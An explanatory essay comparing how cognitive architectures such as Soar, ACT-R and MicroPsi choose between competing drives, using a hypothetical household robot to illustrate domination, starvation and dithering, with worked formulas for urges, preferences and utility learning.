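# How cognitive architectures choose between competing drives, and what that means for safety

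## What drives are and how one can come to dominate

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a whole mind, to which a builder adds knowledge and tasks. The design determines what memories an agent has, how it stores knowledge, and how perception, learning and action connect. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes these parts as independent of any task, and in the two systems it compares, learning cannot change the modules or the links between them. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) estimates that researchers have built about three hundred such designs, and examines 84 of them. Psychologists use some to model human thought, engineers use some as the basis for robots and software agents, and several serve both purposes.

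An agent that runs unsupervised for a long time usually has more than one thing to look after. A drive is a standing source of motivation, such as keeping a battery charged or reducing uncertainty. Unlike a task, a drive returns after the agent has satisfied it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos list the social robot Kismet's three drives as engaging people, engaging toys and resting.

An agent can have several drives at once, but it has only one body. Animals face this problem because feeding, courting, fighting and sleeping mostly exclude one another. Jiang and Pan (2022), in *Neural Control of Action Selection Among Innate Behaviors*, point out that when competing drives require the same motor systems, the nervous system has to select a single behaviour. Arbitration is the procedure that determines which drive or goal controls behaviour. An agent with a single goal does not need it. O'Reilly (2020),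 in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, observes that most models based on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and punishments, have the single overriding goal of collecting as much reward as possible. Their designers still have to settle conflicts between concerns in advance by deciding how much each one contributes to the reward.

### A robot with three drives

A robot that helps in someone's home might have one drive to keep its battery charged, another to keep the rooms tidy, and a third to attend to the resident, who has just asked for water. Each drive has an underlying need, which is a regulated quantity with a current level and a target. Levels run from 0 to 1, and every target is 1.

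| Drive | Level | Weight | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.6 | 1.0 | 60 minutes |
| Tidiness | 0.2 | 0.8 | no deadline |
| Attending to the resident | 0.5 | 1.0 | 10 minutes |

The weight is a number that says how much a drive counts against the others. An urge is the signal that reports how far a need is from its target, scaled by that weight. In the simplest version:

urge = weight × (target − level)

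This gives an urge of 0.40 for charge, 0.64 for tidiness and 0.50 for the resident. Tidiness has the lowest weight but the strongest urge because the rooms are in a bad state. A rule based only on urges would send the robot to pick up newspapers while the resident waited for water. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) allows a curve in place of the straight line, so that small shortfalls produce weak urges and large ones produce much stronger urges. Most such curves would increase tidiness's lead over the other two drives.

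Those urges don't account for urgency, which is how little time is left to meet a need, as distinct from how large its shortfall is. The resident's need is the most urgent of the three but has only the second-largest urge. Papers use these terms differently. *A framework for resolving motivational conflict via attractor dynamics* (Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues, 2020) uses "urgency" for an extra weighting of states near a dangerous extreme, and "drive" for the weighted signal that Mikeda and Goertzel call an urge.

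Satiation is the fall of an urge as its need is met. As the robot tidies, the level rises from 0.2, and once it passes 0.375, the tidiness urge drops below 0.50. If nothing else has changed, the resident's need then has the strongest urge. Whether this happens soon enough depends on how fast the robot works. If each minute of tidying adds 0.01 to the level, the switch takes 17.5 minutes, which is too long because the resident had only ten.

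Satiation removes the pressure to continue but does not correct excess. Homeostasis keeps a quantity near a target, correcting both excess and shortage. Bach (2012), in *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, measured each need by its absolute deviation from a target value, so a surplus raises the urge just as a shortage does. The robot's scale cannot represent a surplus because 1 is both the target and the maximum, so its tidiness drive can switch off but cannot register that a room has become too tidy.

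### The steps of arbitration

Between a need and an action lie six steps, though not every architecture treats each of them as a separate operation.

1. Measure the need. The robot reads its battery gauge and estimates from its camera how tidy the rooms are.
2. Form the urge. It compares each level with the target and applies the weight.
3. Propose goals. It could dock at the charger, clear the table or fetch a glass of water.
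4. Select one. Some rule picks a goal, on the strength of the urges, the time left, the expected result or a mixture of these.
5. Keep or drop it. Halfway through clearing the table, the robot either carries on or gives way to a rival.
6. Update after the result. It measures the levels again and, if it can learn, revises what it expects from that action next time.

Mikeda and Goertzel divide the same cycle into ten stages. The additional stages set the agent's general manner of processing, produce a readable summary of its state before it acts, and limit how far one cycle can shift the agent's motivation. Whether the agent keeps or drops a goal depends on a setting called focus, not on a separate stage. They derive focus from the strength and urgency of the leading goal.

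The fourth step is especially hard to compare across architectures. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that "action selection" may refer to choosing a goal, a task or a motor command, depending on the project. A design can therefore have a careful procedure for choosing movements but almost none for choosing between drives.

A fault early in the sequence can also look like a fault in a later step. Suppose the camera software counts the medicines on the bedside table as clutter. Measured tidiness then stays low however much the robot tidies, so the robot keeps choosing to tidy even though its selection rule is sensible.

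### Lorenz's reservoirs

The idea that drives rise and fall owes much to ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. Konrad Lorenz, one of its founders, proposed that each instinctive behaviour has its own store of energy. In Jiang and Pan's account of the model, internal drives flow into a reservoir like fluid, and an outside stimulus, such as food or an opponent, opens the outflow valve and releases the behaviour. Performing the behaviour discharges the energy. Dawkins (2023) explains in *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough* that, on this model, if the animal never gets the chance to perform the behaviour, the energy builds up until it spills over into inappropriate and damaging behaviour. Lorenz described a hand-raised starling that went through the motions of catching and killing an insect when no insect was there.

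Most scientists have since dropped the model. *Ethology* (1964), a review in the journal *Tuatara*, already described attacks from several directions on the theories of Lorenz and his colleague Niko Tinbergen. Dawkins objects that nobody specified what the motivational energy was, and that the model failed to explain much real behaviour. It does fit some behaviour, though. People sleep longer after losing sleep, and cows lie down more after being kept from lying down.

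Work on fruit flies has revived part of the idea. Jiang and Pan describe experiments in which researchers artificially activated a small group of neurons, known as pC1, in male flies. In one experiment, the males courted moving pieces of rubber band. In another, males that met about ten minutes after the stimulation ended fought intensely. The internal state outlasted the stimulation, and while it lasted the flies needed very little provocation to court or fight.

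In Lorenz's model, performing the behaviour empties the reservoir. Dawkins argues that evolution shaped animals to be rewarded by the circumstances a behaviour usually brings about, not by performing it. The difference matters for robot design because a tidying drive based on Lorenz's model would keep growing in a spotless house until the robot found something to tidy. A homeostatic drive would produce no urge there, since the need is already at its target.

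### Domination and dithering

A drive dominates when it holds control so long that another need stays outside its acceptable range. If the robot tidies until its battery is flat, tidiness has dominated. A drive is starved when it never wins control, however large its shortfall. This can happen without a single dominant rival, since the robot could alternate indefinitely between the charger and the clutter and never bring the resident water. A low weight can also cause starvation. With the simple formula above, a drive of weight 0.3 can never produce an urge above 0.3, so it loses whenever another urge exceeds 0.3.

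Dithering, the opposite failure to domination, is switching between drives so often that none is satisfied. For example, the robot sets off for the kitchen, turns back for a cup on the floor, then turns again for the charger, without completing any of the three tasks.

Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues produced both patterns in one mathematical model. They represent the agent's motivational state as a particle on a landscape with two valleys, one for each motive, such as eating and drinking. The strength of each drive changes the depth of the valleys, and random fluctuations occasionally push the particle over the ridge between them. When the fluctuations are very small, the agent stays stuck on one motive while the landscape keeps its shape. If the rival drive grows enough, the occupied valley can disappear, and the agent then switches motives. But when both drives are strong and equal, the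 two valleys can merge into one halfway between them, and the agent dithers.

They also simulated an agent whose food lay in a cold part of its arena. It set out and turned back several times, and completed the trip only when it was hungry enough. The simulation shows that one mechanism can produce both failures, but because it included only two needs, it is weak evidence of how often either would occur in a robot with many drives. Not all switching is a failure. Animals alternate between activities in bouts of fairly regular length, and the model reproduces that too.

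Jiang and Pan describe neural circuits in which each decision centre inhibits its rivals. When one centre gets slightly ahead, it suppresses the others, so they inhibit it less and it pulls further ahead. This helps an agent decide quickly and cleanly instead of dithering, but it also helps whichever drive is ahead to stay there, and can let that drive dominate.

O'Reilly writes that the human brain develops a kind of tunnel vision when it pursues a chosen goal, sometimes to the point of neglecting other important needs. He gives the example of video games, which hold a player with small, steady signs of progress. Tidying offers the same kind of signs, one for every object put away, though his article is an opinion piece about human motivation and does not test any robot.

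A drive that is useful in itself can still cause harm when it dominates. The resident benefits from a tidy house, but a robot dominated by its tidiness drive may neglect other needs, leaving the resident thirsty or itself stranded with a flat battery. It may also tidy too much. If it is still under pressure to tidy once the newspapers are gone, it may start on unopened letters, a half-finished jigsaw or the tablets laid out for the evening. Curiosity can similarly lead the robot from learning the layout of the house to searching private drawers. A drive for reassurance that has the robot look in on the resident now and then could, if it dominated, make it wake the resident every hour to ask whether all is well.

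Mikeda and Goertzel warn against a similar case, an agent that tries to maximise nurturing forever, "like some pathological caretaker". They propose that the agent instead bring each need into an acceptable band and keep it there, as a healthy organism regulates its temperature or blood sugar. They offer this as a design principle, and the analogy with the body does not show that an agent's needs will stay within a given set of bands.

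In the example, tidiness is the drive most likely to dominate, even though it has the lowest weight of the three. The people living in the house undo the work, so the level of tidiness may never come near its target. There is also nearly always something to tidy within reach, whereas the resident asks for water only now and then.

### Built-in drives, or rules and learned values

Architectures differ over where motivation comes from. Some build drives into their fixed design. Others provide general machinery for applying rules, storing memories and learning, and what the agent pursues depends on the knowledge loaded into it and the values it learns. Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich (2014), in *A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents*, complained that established architectures such as ACT-R concentrate on "higher" functions and leave out how goals arise and acquire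 their value. They named MicroPsi and CLARION among the few exceptions. They were promoting a rival model, in which every need derives from a bodily one, but their distinction between existing architectures does not depend on that model.

Six cognitive architectures cover most of the range. Soar, which John Laird developed with Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, is mainly a basis for general-purpose AI agents. John Anderson's ACT-R is mainly a tool for modelling human behaviour. Joscha Bach based MicroPsi on the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory. LIDA, by Stan Franklin and colleagues, implements global workspace theory, Bernard Baars's theory of consciousness. Ron Sun's *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024) presents his architecture, CLARION, as a comprehensive theory of the mind with a subsystem for motivation. OpenCog comes from Ben Goertzel and colleagues,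 and *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) credits Bach's work on the Psi model as an inspiration for OpenCog's motivational side.

Soar and ACT-R leave motivation to rules and learned values, while MicroPsi, CLARION and OpenCog have built-in drives. LIDA fits neither group well because it is designed to draw motivation from feelings and emotions instead of built-in drives.

The division applies to architectures, but not necessarily to the agents people build with them. Kotseruba and Tsotsos caution that an agent may have features its architecture lacks. For example, a programmer can write Soar rules that send a robot to its charger when the battery runs low. But with built-in drives, a designer can put a limit on tidying in the fixed structure, where learning does not change it, whereas a limit that is just another rule or learned value can be revised as the robot learns.

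## Soar and ACT-R: rules and learned values decide

Soar and ACT-R have no built-in drives. A robot running either one would not charge its battery, tidy the rooms or fetch water until someone gave it the knowledge to do so. In Soar, that knowledge is mainly rules, each with conditions and actions, and according to the Soar manual, the architecture cannot solve any problem without them. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, adds that Soar has no predefined goal structure and no intrinsic reward.

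The case for this design is that it makes motivation a kind of knowledge, which people can inspect and change. If the robot tidies too much, some rule or learned number is responsible, and the designer can print that rule, read its conditions and rewrite it. A rule can also refer to anything the robot knows, such as who is in the room or what the resident asked for this morning, whereas a simple drive has only a level, a target and a weight. The robot also has no unintended background urges, so it has nothing to pursue when its tasks run out.

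Rosie, a Soar agent, learns new tasks from instructions in ordinary language. Laird reports that in simulation it learned patrols in which a robot visits rooms, cleans up and raises the alarm if there is a fire. Its teachers did not have to build in a drive for cleanliness or safety. Laird says Soar agents do well on specific, well-defined tasks, but concedes that Rosie does not get far without a person closely guiding it. That is a serious limitation for a robot left alone in a house, because whoever supplies the rules has to foresee the conflicts between them.

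Inspection gets harder as the number of rules grows. TacAir-Soar, which simulated military pilots for training exercises, has more than 8,000 rules. A designer could read them all and still not foresee how they would interact, and according to the manual, rules written separately may produce inconsistent preferences. *NL2GenSym* (2025) aims to make rules easier to write by using large language models to turn natural language into Soar rules. A carer might then state a limit on tidying in plain words, though someone would still have to check the resulting rules.

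### How Soar chooses an operator

An operator is Soar's unit of deliberate action. It can be as small as moving forward or as large as clearing a table, and a state can have only one selected operator at a time. Rules do not compete with one another, since every rule whose conditions match fires at once. They propose operators and attach preferences to them, and the operators compete. Once no more rules are ready to fire, a fixed procedure goes through the preferences in this order:

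1. **Require.** If exactly one operator has a "require" preference and no rule prohibits it, Soar selects it and stops. If two operators have one, or if a rule prohibits the required operator, Soar reaches an impasse.
2. **Acceptable.** Soar collects the operators that rules have proposed as candidates.
3. **Prohibit.** It removes every prohibited candidate.
4. **Reject.** It removes every rejected candidate.
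5. **Better and worse.** It removes any candidate that a rule ranks below another candidate.
6. **Best.** If any remaining candidate is "best", it removes those that are not.
7. **Worst.** It removes candidates marked "worst", unless all of them are.
8. **Indifferent.** If rules mark the remaining candidates as equally good, Soar picks one at random, and numeric preferences can bias the pick. If not, it reaches an impasse.

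From the fourth step on, Soar stops as soon as only one candidate remains.

Suppose the household robot can mop the hall, clear the table, dock at its charger or fetch water. Mopping has earned it a lot of reward and has a learned value of 100, while fetching water has a value of 2. The resident is walking along the hall, and a rule prohibits mopping while anyone is there. Soar removes mopping at the third step and does not use the learned values until the eighth, so the prohibition is a veto that no value, however high, can override.

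Laird presents this as a safety advantage. If a designer already knows that something is dangerous, a rule can exclude it from the start, so the robot does not have to learn the danger from bad outcomes. But this protection depends on the rule's conditions. If the camera misses the resident, the rule does not match and does not veto the mopping operator. Even when the rule does veto mopping, the robot can still choose another operator that wets the floor.

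A designer might write the same limit with "reject" instead of "prohibit" and see no difference in testing, because both preferences remove a candidate. But if another rule requires mopping, perhaps because visitors are due, the robot mops a hall with someone in it, because the first step checks for prohibitions but not for rejections. Penn State's *SOAR*, a teaching page on preferences, notes that simple programs rarely use "require" or "prohibit" and that using them is often unwise. That advice is reasonable for a small exercise, but a limit that has to hold against every other rule needs "prohibit".

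A rule that lets one drive dominate is just as easy to write. For example, a rule could mark tidying "best" whenever the robot is switched on. The rule matches on every cycle, so tidying always beats charging and fetching water at the sixth step, and their learned values never come into play. The preference doesn't weaken as the rooms get tidier, because it isn't tied to any quantity that falls. Tidying loses control only if the robot finds nothing to tidy or another rule outranks this one. If people keep leaving things out, the battery may run out before either happens.

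The designer can fix this in two simple ways. One is to add conditions, so that tidying is "best" only while tidiness is below 0.6 and charge is above 0.3. Soar withdraws a preference as soon as the rule behind it stops matching, so the preference for tidying now satiates, though abruptly rather than gradually. The other is to add a second rule that makes fetching water "better" than tidying whenever the resident has asked for it. Soar then removes tidying at the fifth step, before it considers "best" preferences. The manual describes this order as counter-intuitive, but justifies it on the grounds that explicit knowledge about how two options compare should outweigh knowledge about one of them alone.

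Penn State's page has a small program with two needs, hunger and thirst. One rule proposes eating when the agent is hungry, another ranks eating above drinking, and a third ends the eating once the hunger is satisfied. But the program records hunger only as yes or no, so the agent deals with slight hunger before severe thirst. If hunger returned as fast as the agent could eat, it would never drink. A programmer could avoid this by storing a level and weight for each need and writing rules to compare them, but Soar does not supply such rules or check that they exist.

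### When the rules give no answer

Soar can detect when its knowledge is not enough to choose between options. It then creates a substate, a temporary workspace whose goal is to resolve the impasse. A formula that compares urges, by contrast, nearly always picks one, even when the difference between the top two is too small to be meaningful.

The manual distinguishes four kinds of impasse. A tie arises when two operators are acceptable and no preference separates them. A conflict arises when one rule ranks docking above tidying and another ranks them the other way round. A constraint failure arises when "require" and "prohibit" preferences are incompatible. A no-change impasse arises when no rule proposes an operator, or when the selected operator stays in place because the robot does not know how to carry it out or the action takes time.

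When docking and tidying tie, the substate can simulate each option, recall what happened last week, or ask the resident. It then creates a new preference that lets the original choice go ahead. Whether the robot deliberates at all depends on how the designer wrote the proposals. According to Soar's tutorial, "indifferent" is for cases where the designer knows that neither operator is better, not where nobody knows which is better. If every drive's operators carry that mark, Soar chooses between the drives at random, without reaching an impasse.

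Soar also uses substates to carry out large operators. If no rule directly implements fetching water, Soar creates a substate and selects smaller operators there, such as going to the kitchen and filling a glass. Meanwhile it keeps checking the preferences at the higher level, so a low-battery rule can interrupt the trip halfway, and if the resident pours the water herself, the proposal to fetch it disappears along with the substate. Deliberation takes time, but Laird notes that an agent can keep track of that time and settle for a poor or even random choice when it has to act quickly.

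A constraint failure is harder to escape. Suppose one rule requires docking when the charge falls below 0.1, and another prohibits docking while someone is standing beside the charger. If both rules match, the procedure stops at its first step, before collecting the other candidates, so the robot cannot act on its other drives either, such as by fetching water. Additional preferences cannot resolve this kind of impasse. The robot has to change the situation until one of the rules stops matching, for instance by asking the person to move, and it can do that only if someone has given it the necessary knowledge. The conflict keeps the robot from hitting the person while docking, but does not supply a safe alternative.

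When a substate produces a result, Soar can turn the reasoning behind it into a permanent rule, which is called chunking. The next time the same situation comes up, the rule fires and the robot doesn't have to deliberate. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) compares this to a program updating its own source code. The rule's conditions come from what the robot examined while reasoning, so if it compared tidying with docking and never checked the battery, the rule will ignore the battery too. Laird describes a recent version of chunking that makes the learned rule correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, but that reasoning may have left something out.

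### What reward adds in Soar

Soar's reinforcement learning works on the numeric preferences that the last step uses. Each number estimates the future reward from choosing an operator in a given situation, and if several rules supply numbers for the same operator, Soar adds them. After the choice, it adjusts the total:

change = learning rate × (reward + discount × next value − current value)

Soar's default learning rate is 0.3, and its default discount, which makes later reward count for less, is 0.9. Its *Reinforcement Learning* chapter gives an example in which the current operator has a value of 1.3, the reward is 1.0 and the next operator has a value of 0.5. The current operator's value changes by 0.3 × (1.0 + 0.45 − 1.3), or 0.045, which Soar divides equally between the two rules that made up the original value.

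Rules also create the rewards. If several rules create rewards at once, Soar also adds those, so 1.0 for a cleared table and −0.2 for keeping the resident waiting make 0.8. A programmer can label each reward with its source, but the learning mechanism doesn't use the labels. Because Soar learns from the total, a large enough reward for tidying can offset any amount of neglect elsewhere, and the learned value doesn't show which need went unmet.

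A small programming error can make this worse. Soar does not mark rewards as collected, so if the reward for putting away one cup stays in working memory, Soar collects it again on every cycle and credits it to whatever operator has just run. With a reward of 1.0 and the default discount, if the robot kept tidying, the value of tidying would climb towards 10 (since 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10), ten times what the designer intended for one cup.

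Learned values can reflect that a drive has been satisfied, but only if the rules that hold them are detailed enough. If the rules have separate conditions for messy and tidy rooms, the robot can learn that tidying is worth 3 in a messy room and nothing in a tidy one. If the conditions leave out the state of the room, tidying has a single value, which a history of messy rooms keeps high. Learned values also survive a reset. In Soar's tutorial, an agent that can move left or right keeps its values after reinitialisation, and over another 20 runs it moves left less and less often.

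Learned values affect a choice only when the other preferences leave it open. How far they can let one drive dominate depends on how often that happens. The more rules a designer writes, the fewer conflicts between drives are left for learning from reward to decide.

### Reward from emotion

The rewards described so far depend on a programmer deciding what to reward. Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009) looked for a more general source of reward in appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories in which emotions result from evaluating a situation against one's goals. In *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*, they built a version of Soar that scores each event on dimensions such as suddenness, relevance to the goal, and conduciveness (how much the event helps). They implemented eleven of the sixteen dimensions in the psychologist Klaus Scherer's theory.

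The model combines the numeric scores into one intensity. It averages most of them and multiplies the average by a surprise factor:

surprise = (1 − OP) × (1 − DE) + OP × DE

OP is the probability the agent assigned to the outcome, and DE is how far the event departed from what the agent expected. Suppose the robot predicts with a probability of 0.9 that it will clear the table, and it succeeds. DE is 0, so the surprise factor is 0.1. If the other scores average 0.8, the intensity is 0.08. The intensity would be 0.4 if the robot had predicted success with a probability of 0.5, and zero if it had been certain.

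Marinier and colleagues did not want any single appraisal to determine the intensity, so they avoided multiplying all the scores together, which would let one zero cancel the rest. They cited a 2004 model by Gratch and Marsella as an example of that method. Their own formula still contains one multiplication, so a fully expected event has no intensity however much it matters. In their test task, an agent presses a button when a light comes on. The light produces joy at full intensity, but the intensity drops to zero as soon as the agent confirms that it had expected the light.

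The dissertation *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning* goes further and uses emotion to motivate reinforcement learning. Routine tidying would become less rewarding to the household robot as the outcome became predictable, whether or not the rooms were clean, so the decline would only resemble satiation. Fetching water would lose its reward in the same way, however thirsty the resident was, while tidying would stay rewarding in a chaotic household that kept surprising the robot. The 2009 paper tested whether the model's behaviour was qualitatively consistent with the theories behind it, not whether it kept several drives in balance. In his 2022 introduction, Laird rated Soar's use of emotion as "partial" and wrote that the approach needed more work.

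### ACT-R's single goal

ACT-R is also built around rules, called productions, but it fires only one at a time. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by an outsider to the field, treats productions as the architecture's actions. So rules compete directly in ACT-R, whereas Soar uses them as evidence for choosing between operators.

Each module in ACT-R communicates through a buffer that holds one item. The goal buffer therefore holds one goal, and productions respond to that goal together with the contents of the other buffers. This means a drive can be excluded before the robot compares any options. If every production for charging requires the current goal to be charging, none of them can match while the goal is to tidy, however valuable they are. To prevent this, the modeller has to write at least one production that matches when the battery is low during tidying and replaces the goal.

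When several productions match, ACT-R picks the one with the highest utility. An older version calculated utility as

U = PG − C

where P is the probability of reaching the goal with that production, G is the value of the goal and C is the expected cost. Both G and C are in units of time, so G amounts to how long the goal is worth working on. With G at 20 seconds, a method that succeeds 95% of the time and takes 4 seconds has a utility of 15, and one that succeeds 80% of the time and takes 9 seconds has a utility of 7.

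G belongs to the current goal and is the same for every production that competes to serve it. The formula therefore compares ways of tidying, but does little to determine whether the robot should be tidying. A subgoal can never be worth more than the main goal it serves, because its value is rG − b, where G is the value of the main goal, r is the chance that the main goal will succeed once the subgoal is done, and b is the time the main goal will still take after that. If the main goal is worth 20 seconds, r is 0.9 and b is 5 seconds, the subgoal is worth 13 seconds.

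By the time terry (2009) posted a list of learning rules for Python ACT-R, a version of the architecture in the Python language, PG − C was already the "old" rule. The newer one learns utility directly from reward:

U(n) = U(n−1) + α[R(n) − U(n−1)]

U(n) is the utility after the nth update, R(n) is the reward and α is the learning rate. *Utility Learning* (2020), a set of notes on the official tutorial, gives the default α as 0.2. If a production starts at 0 and receives a reward of 2 each time, its utility rises to 0.4, then 0.72, and after ten rewards to about 1.79. Each production that led up to a reward receives that reward minus the time since ACT-R selected the production.

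That subtraction favours quick jobs. If the robot gets a reward of 6 for putting away a cup, which takes 4 seconds, R is 2 and the utility of tidying settles at 2. Fetching water takes 60 seconds, so a reward of 61.5 gives it a utility of only 1.5. Tidying has the higher utility even though the designer set the reward for water more than ten times as high.

### How noise affects the choice

ACT-R adds random noise to each utility before comparing them. The chance of choosing a production is then approximately proportional to

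exp(U / (√2 × s))

where s sets the amount of noise. With s at 0.25, utilities of 2.0 for tidying and 1.5 for attending to the resident give tidying about 80% of the choices. If the gap grows to 2.0, tidying gets about 99.7%.

The effect of those percentages depends on how often the robot chooses. Suppose it chooses once every two minutes and the resident needs water within ten, which gives it five chances to help. If it picks tidying 80% of the time, it will miss all five in about a third of such cases. At 99.7%, it would attend to the resident about once in 287 choices, or once every nine and a half hours. Tidying then dominates even though no rule excludes the resident.

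More noise would help. Doubling s to 0.5 lowers the second figure to about 94%, or one visit in every 18 choices. *Simple utility learning*, a guide to Python ACT-R, explains that noise controls how much a model explores options other than the one with the highest utility. But the noise doesn't depend on urgency, so it can make the robot tidy when the resident badly needs help, or do the reverse.

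Learning can also stop the robot from acting on a drive. Suppose one trip for water takes 90 seconds because a chair is in the way. R is now 61.5 − 90, or −28.5, and a single update lowers the utility of attending from 1.5 to −4.5. With s at 0.25, the robot would choose to attend about once in a hundred million times. Since ACT-R updates only the productions it has used, the robot would almost never get to correct this estimate after the chair was moved. Modellers normally match the noise to the size of the rewards, which makes such an extreme case unlikely. Even then, the less often the robot tries an action, the more slowly it can correct a bad estimate of its utility.

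Utility isn't directly tied to need, either. It reflects how much reward a production has led to in the past, so it doesn't fall as the rooms become tidy unless the rewards fall too. As in Soar, the modeller can add a condition so that the tidying production matches only when there is clutter. *Reinforcement learning for production based cognitive models* examines replacing ACT-R's learning method with versions of Q-learning, a standard technique that also estimates future reward. The motivation is that large models are hard to write by hand. A better learning method could improve the estimates, but it would still need a reward that reflected all of the robot's needs.

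### Threaded cognition

People often pursue more than one goal at once, as when they talk while driving. To model this, Dario Salvucci and Niels Taatgen proposed threaded cognition in 2008. It lets ACT-R hold several active goals, each with its own thread of processing. The threads share the architecture's resources, such as vision, memory and the hands. A thread takes a resource when that resource is free and releases it after using it. If several threads are ready to fire a production, the one that has gone longest without a turn goes first.

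This removes one cause of starvation. If tidying, charging and attending each have a thread with a production ready, each thread fires one within three turns, however high the utility of tidying. Utilities only decide between productions that serve the same goal.

The rule shares out turns without regard to need, so a thread for a nearly flat battery gets the same treatment as one for a slightly untidy shelf. A thread that gets a turn to think may still have to wait to use the body. If the tidying thread is using the robot's arm, the attending thread can decide to fill a glass but can't do it until the arm is free. Because threads release a resource after every piece of work, they can also lose it before they finish a task. For example, the attending thread drives the robot to the kitchen and releases the wheels while the arm reaches for a glass, and the tidying thread then takes the wheels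 and heads for the sofa. Threaded cognition works well for driving and talking because they mostly use different parts of the body. The robot's three drives all need the same wheels, so taking equal turns could leave it switching between tasks without finishing any.

### ACT-RΦ

Christopher Dancy's ACT-RΦ gives ACT-R a simulated body by connecting it to HumMod, a computer model of human physiology with thousands of variables. It also adds a component for affect, or basic emotional states. Dancy and colleagues used it to model how stress affects people doing mental subtraction. Changes in the simulated body, such as a rise in stress hormones, alter the cognitive system's settings, so the same knowledge can produce different behaviour at different levels of stress.

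Ordinary ACT-R has no quantities that rise and fall whether or not a production refers to them. A simulated body adds such quantities, which can help arbitrate between drives. For example, the body loses water over time and regains it by drinking. A thirst signal based on its water level can therefore grow while the agent ignores it and fall after the agent drinks, without a programmer writing a rule for each stage.

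The benefit extends only to needs that have a physiology, such as hunger and thirst. Tidiness has none, so a tidying production would still depend on its conditions and its learned utility. A bodily signal also has to have a large enough effect to change which production the agent selects. If thirst adds 1.0 to the utility of drinking when tidying is ahead by 3.0, tidying still leads by 2.0, and at the noise level used above the agent goes on tidying about 99.7% of the time.

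## MicroPsi: needs that can be satisfied compete for a single motive

In MicroPsi, every need is a quantity that falls and has to be restored, including social and mental needs with no physiological basis. The agent learns which situations restore which need, and those situations become its goals. The underlying Psi theory comes from Dörner and his group at the University of Bamberg. Bach (2016), in *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture*, dates the first version of his software to 2003–2007 and the second to 2012 onwards.

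### Dörner's steam engine

*Das Leben von Ψ* ("The Life of Psi"), by Dörner, Schaub and Detje, explains the theory through a simulated steam engine on wheels, named Psi, that lives on an island with 45 places. Psi burns oil from sunflowers and hazelnuts and fills its boiler from puddles. In some places, falling rocks or branches damage it. Psi can't stay beside the sunflowers, because its water would run out.

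They picture each need as a tank with a target level, and credit Lorenz with the first model of this kind. But Psi's tank works in the opposite direction from Lorenz's reservoir. It empties as the engine runs, and only taking in water refills it. Making drinking movements at a dry puddle would not refill it, so Dawkins's objection to Lorenz does not apply to Psi.

Dörner and colleagues class water, oil and freedom from damage as material needs. They add certainty, competence and affiliation (belonging to a group) as informational needs. Psi could function without the informational needs, but they improve its chances of survival. *PSI* (2013), a later account of the theory in English, describes five basic human needs.

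Each need has a "motivator", which adds up the shortfall over time and takes the logarithm of the total. If the household robot worked this way, a shortfall of 0.1 lasting 100 minutes would add up to 10, while a shortfall of 0.8 lasting five minutes would add up to 4. The natural logarithms are about 2.3 and 1.4, so the small, old shortfall would produce the stronger need. This helps neglected drives, because a need keeps growing while the robot ignores it.

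A "motive selector" then gives control to the need with the highest motive strength:

motive strength = strength of the need × expected success

If the robot expects a 50% chance of making up the old shortfall and a 90% chance of making up the new one, the motive strengths are 1.15 and 1.25, so it works on the new one. Dörner and colleagues justify the multiplication by arguing that it makes little sense to pursue a goal that can't currently be reached. The drawback is that a need with almost no expected success almost never wins, however long it has gone unmet.

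### Why many needs instead of one reward

Bach, Coutinho and Lichtinger (2019) argue in *Extending MicroPsi's Model of Motivation and Emotion for Conversational Agents* that human behaviour does not come from a single reward or a unified utility function, which would rank every outcome on one scale. If intelligent agents are mainly learning systems, what they become depends on what they respond to, so a builder has to find a set of needs that covers the full range of relevant behaviour.

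Psychologists in Dörner's tradition reach a similar position by studying people. In *The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving*, Güss, Burger and Dörner (2017) argue that motivation, emotion and cognition interact and cannot be studied separately. Volkmer and Alsabah (2022), who built a simulation on Psi theory in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior*, share Schaat and colleagues' complaint that most architectures leave out where goals come from. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), which proposes a different architecture, says MicroPsi explains the origin of goals in the most detail.

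For a robot left alone in a house, separate needs have a practical advantage over Soar's summed rewards, because more tidying doesn't raise the level of the attending need and a designer can see which need is unmet. Bach also requires every goal to serve at least one built-in need, so it is always possible to say what a goal is for.

The agent still has to compare its needs on one scale when it picks a motive, so in any single choice their weights act much like the terms of a reward function. The difference appears over a series of choices, because each success weakens the case for doing the same thing again. A harder problem is deciding which needs to include. If nobody gives the robot a need whose level falls when it opens private drawers, its other needs may give it reasons to continue.

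### Which needs MicroPsi has

The 2019 version sorts needs into three groups:

| Group | Needs |
|---|---|
| Physiological | Food, water, rest, health or avoidance of pain, a suitable temperature |
| Social | Affiliation, nurturing (reducing another's suffering), legitimacy (keeping to internalised norms), status, justice, affection, intimacy |
| Cognitive | Competence, uncertainty reduction, aesthetics |

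The household robot's need to recharge corresponds to MicroPsi's need for food, and attending to the resident is close to the need for nurturing. Tidiness has no exact counterpart. MicroPsi's need for aesthetics includes seeking order, but Bach mainly means order in the agent's mental representations, along with a preference for certain sights.

Survival is missing from the table because Bach treats it as an abstract concept, not a need, in *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*. An agent that eats, drinks and avoids injury will tend to survive anyway, but it has no separate survival drive that could come to dominate the others. Bach also weights uncertainty about something by how much that thing matters to the agent's other needs. A robot built this way has a stronger urge to find out why the charger isn't working than to find out what is in a drawer.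 This weighting restrains curiosity without banning it, but how well it works depends on how accurately the robot estimates what matters.

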